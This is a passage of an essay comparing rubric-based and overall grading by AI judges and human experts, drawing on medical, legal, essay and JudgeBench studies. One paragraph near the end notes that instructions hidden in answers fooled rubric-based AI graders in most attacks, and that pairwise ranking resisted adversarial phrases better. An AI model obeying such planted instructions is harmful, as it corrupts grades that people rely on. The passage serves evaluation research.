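Judges can apply experts' criteria fairly well. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench criteria with those of physicians and found a macro-F1 of 0.709, where random verdicts would score about 0.5 or less. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, repeated the test on 3,000 answers and got 0.707. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports 0.76 for its own medical rubrics, but the judge's scores for whole cases correlated at only 0.54 with the physicians'. A judge can therefore be right about most criteria and still give totals that differ a lot from a physician's.

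Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 81.8% of the variation in their judgements remained unexplained after accounting for the physician and the criterion. Even with written criteria, graders still have to use a lot of judgement in each case.

These agreement figures don't show that the criteria deserve the marks assigned to them, so the training results are more useful here. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. In some runs the reward was a judge's overall rating, and in others the judge also had a model-written rubric. The table shows the HealthBench scores.

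| Was a reference answer available? | Overall rating alone | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Yes | 31.7% | 35.9% |

The rubric added 8 points without reference answers and 4 points with them. But HealthBench also uses rubrics and tends to give long answers higher scores, so some of the gain may come from learning to meet more criteria. The team's main experiment also included GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions graded without rubrics. Rubric-based training beat training on plain ratings by up to a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

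In all the rubric runs behind these figures, the judge read the criteria and then gave one overall grade from 1 to 10. This worked better than adding up points, so the best training result for rubrics is also evidence for overall judgement.

### Qualities that nobody listed

The classic objection to criteria comes from university teaching. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that nobody can fully list in advance what makes complex work good. An essay can make every required point in a clear order and still be dull, while another impresses an expert with an argument that isn't in any marking scheme. Adding a criterion for that argument doesn't help much, because the next essay may be excellent for some other reason.

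In notes for a keynote talk, Sadler describes an alternative in which the grader makes an overall judgement first and explains it afterwards. Students still get reasons, which the grader chooses to fit the work, but they can't see the criteria beforehand. According to Bloxham in *Mark My Words*, universities adopted preset criteria partly out of fairness to students, and some have made them compulsory.

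Schools can grade work without a list of criteria by using comparative judgement. Judges choose the better of two pieces of work at a time, and a statistical method such as the Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into a scale. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they score one thing alone.

No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement to schools, now uses AI for 90% of the judgements and people for the other 10%. *The black box of AI assessment*, by Christodoulou and Wheadon, reports that the company's AI judges agree with human judges on 82–83% of comparisons of creative writing, while two people agree on about 85%. With AI judges, pupils' scores also rise with age along the expected curve, and are about as consistent from one session to the next as with human judges.

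Christodoulou and Wheadon are the company's director of education and chief executive, and the post promotes its product. The results also don't rule out that the AI judges reward length. A judge that only counted words might show pupils improving with age, because older children write more, and it would agree with people fairly often if they favour longer essays too. Christodoulou has tried to think of a way to fool the AI judges and hasn't found one, but pupils may once they know an AI is marking them. The company's human judges see every piece twice, which should expose any habit of the AI judges that people dislike, but not a habit that people share.

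### Lawyers who graded both ways

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers grade answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, under instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, such as depth and precision. Each lawyer scored answers with an expert-written rubric on some tasks and chose the better of two answers on others. The team then checked how well each method recovered the intended order of quality.

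| | Rubric | Choosing the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| How often the higher-level answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The gap between the correlations is so large because each correlation pools many lawyers' views. The team collected about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice independently has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority is right 93% of the time, compared with 64% if the chance is 54.2%.

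Length complicates the result. In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-level answer was also the longer one, so a judge who always picked the longer answer would have done far better than the lawyers. To separate length from level, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answers, had Claude write longer versions of the weaker ones, and showed the new pairs to 12 of the same lawyers. The excellent answers had won 70.3% of the original comparisons but won only 43.7% of the new ones.

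If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the win rate at equal length would be halfway between the two, at 57%, which is close to the rubric's 54.2%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the team didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, and the longer versions may also have contained better analysis.

The intended order could also be wrong, since it assumes that Claude produced answers of the quality it was told to produce. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the higher-level answers earned more points for their content but lost more to penalties for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. If those penalties were correct, the answers deserved to lose the points. Nagl adds that real answers differ in which issues they discuss, and rubrics capture those differences well, whereas these answers were made better or worse in every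 respect at once.

### Good lists, bad lists and a single scale

A bad rubric can be worse than no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the correct answer from pairs of answers in JudgeBench.

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Naively generated | 42.9% |
| Generated after seeing sample answers | 66.8% |
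| Refined | 73.3% |

The refinement splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes criteria that overlap or favour the wrong answers, and gives less weight to correlated criteria. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The comparison between 73.3% and 55.6% is uneven, though, because the model that wrote the refined rubrics had seen sample answers by GPT-4o and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the judge without a rubric had no such help. When the samples came from GPT-4o alone, accuracy was 62.3%, so about 7 of the 18 points gained didn't depend on Gemini's answers.

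*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, compared five grading methods on four sets of work that experts had already graded. All five methods used a rubric. In the simplest, called "single rubric", the judge gives one overall grade using a scale that describes each grade. Two other methods have the judge assess separate criteria and then combine the results. The last two use software to rewrite or tune the instructions.

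The table shows the average error for two of the five models tested, as a share of the scale.

| Work graded | GPT-4.1, one grade | GPT-4.1, separate criteria | Claude 3.5 Haiku, one grade | Claude 3.5 Haiku, separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 18.0% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 13.3% | 38.7% |
| Answers to biology questions | 12.0% | 14.4% | 26.3% | 15.5% |
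| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

One overall grade was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons. On the biology questions, separate criteria helped Claude 3.5 Haiku and two other small models. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in a single prompt.

The reference grades may have favoured the simple method. Experts had graded the essays on the same overall scale, while the biology questions, where separate criteria did best, came with itemised lists. For the essays and the harmful requests, a model wrote the separate criteria and the team tuned their weights on artificial examples, so poor lists may explain some of the errors. The study's headline result, a drop in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares stronger models with older or smaller ones that used the same single rubric, so it isn't evidence for the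 simple method.

Other experiments also give mixed results. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) had model judges decide whether a reference supports an answer. Judging the whole answer at once was 7 to 16 points more accurate than checking it piece by piece on one dataset, 2 to 7 points more accurate on a second, and no better on a third. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found that, for essays and instruction-following, adding context and a few representative examples to a rubric brought a model's grades closer to people's, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further apart.

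### Does a judge without a rubric see true quality?

Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges working without the rubric preferred the medical answers a model gave before training to those it gave afterwards. That preference may not be reliable, because such judges can also be swayed by length or polish, and so can experts, as the lawyers showed. A preference for length can't explain this result, since the answers the judges preferred were only about a third as long. Their instructions to count false claims are more likely to have biased them.

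Physicians would have to compare the same pairs to settle which verdict was right, with enough time to read them and without seeing the rubric or knowing which answer came from the trained model. The lawyers typically spent under two minutes on a comparison, but in half of the pairs the longer answer had about 600 or more extra words, which alone take two and a half minutes to read. Each lawyer saw the same three answers in different pairs, so they had already read some of the text, but many probably still skimmed.

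The physicians should therefore check the medical claims before choosing an answer, and compare some pairs again after an editor has cut the longer answer to the length of the shorter one. Patients could also read the answers and explain what they would do next, because accurate advice isn't much use to someone who can't tell whether to go to hospital. A sample of 400 pairs on which the rubric and the overall judgement disagree would measure each side's share of the verdicts to within about 5 percentage points.

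Adding more AI judges can't replace this comparison. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another, but not more with people.

### Using both

One way to combine the methods is to give the judge a full list of criteria and let it weigh them, as in the best runs by Gunjal and colleagues. *PReMISE* (2026) does this for pairs of answers. The judge gives one verdict, with instructions that not every criterion applies to every comparison. A judge with this freedom could ignore "Uses a set" if the dictionary answer works. It could also ignore a criterion that matters, and the developer would be less likely to notice than with a table of points.

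Comparing answers with the help of a rubric may lose little accuracy. Nagl describes a study of US law exams in which this method matched ordinary rubric grading. Comparison might also be harder to cheat. In other work that Nagl cites, instructions hidden in an answer fooled rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attacks on average, and pairwise ranking resisted some adversarial phrases better than scoring did. Nagl found no tests of a promising variant in which the judge compares each answer with fixed examples and gives a reason for every criterion.

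Another option is to keep only a few firm requirements and judge the rest of the answer as a whole. An answer that fails any requirement gets zero, however good the rest is.

| Task | Firm requirements | What to judge as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting email addresses | Every address in the text, and no others | Nothing |
| Code that removes duplicates | The right output on varied tests | Whether the code is easy to read and maintain |
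| Advice on a possible emergency | Sends the patient to hospital if necessary | Whether the patient can understand and act on it |
| A law exam | Uses the law that applies | How well the student argues for the conclusion |
| A short story | Any length or format that the prompt sets | Everything else |

For the duplicate-removal task, this scheme rejects `list(set(xs))` and compares the loop and dictionary solutions on readability. The judge still needs information about who will use the code, and its bias toward length or markdown can still affect the overall grade.

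The experiments by Gunjal and colleagues support using a judge that reads a full list, so they are only indirect evidence for this shorter version. Firm requirements also need more careful checking than ordinary criteria. If "Uses a set" were a firm requirement, the dictionary answer would get zero.
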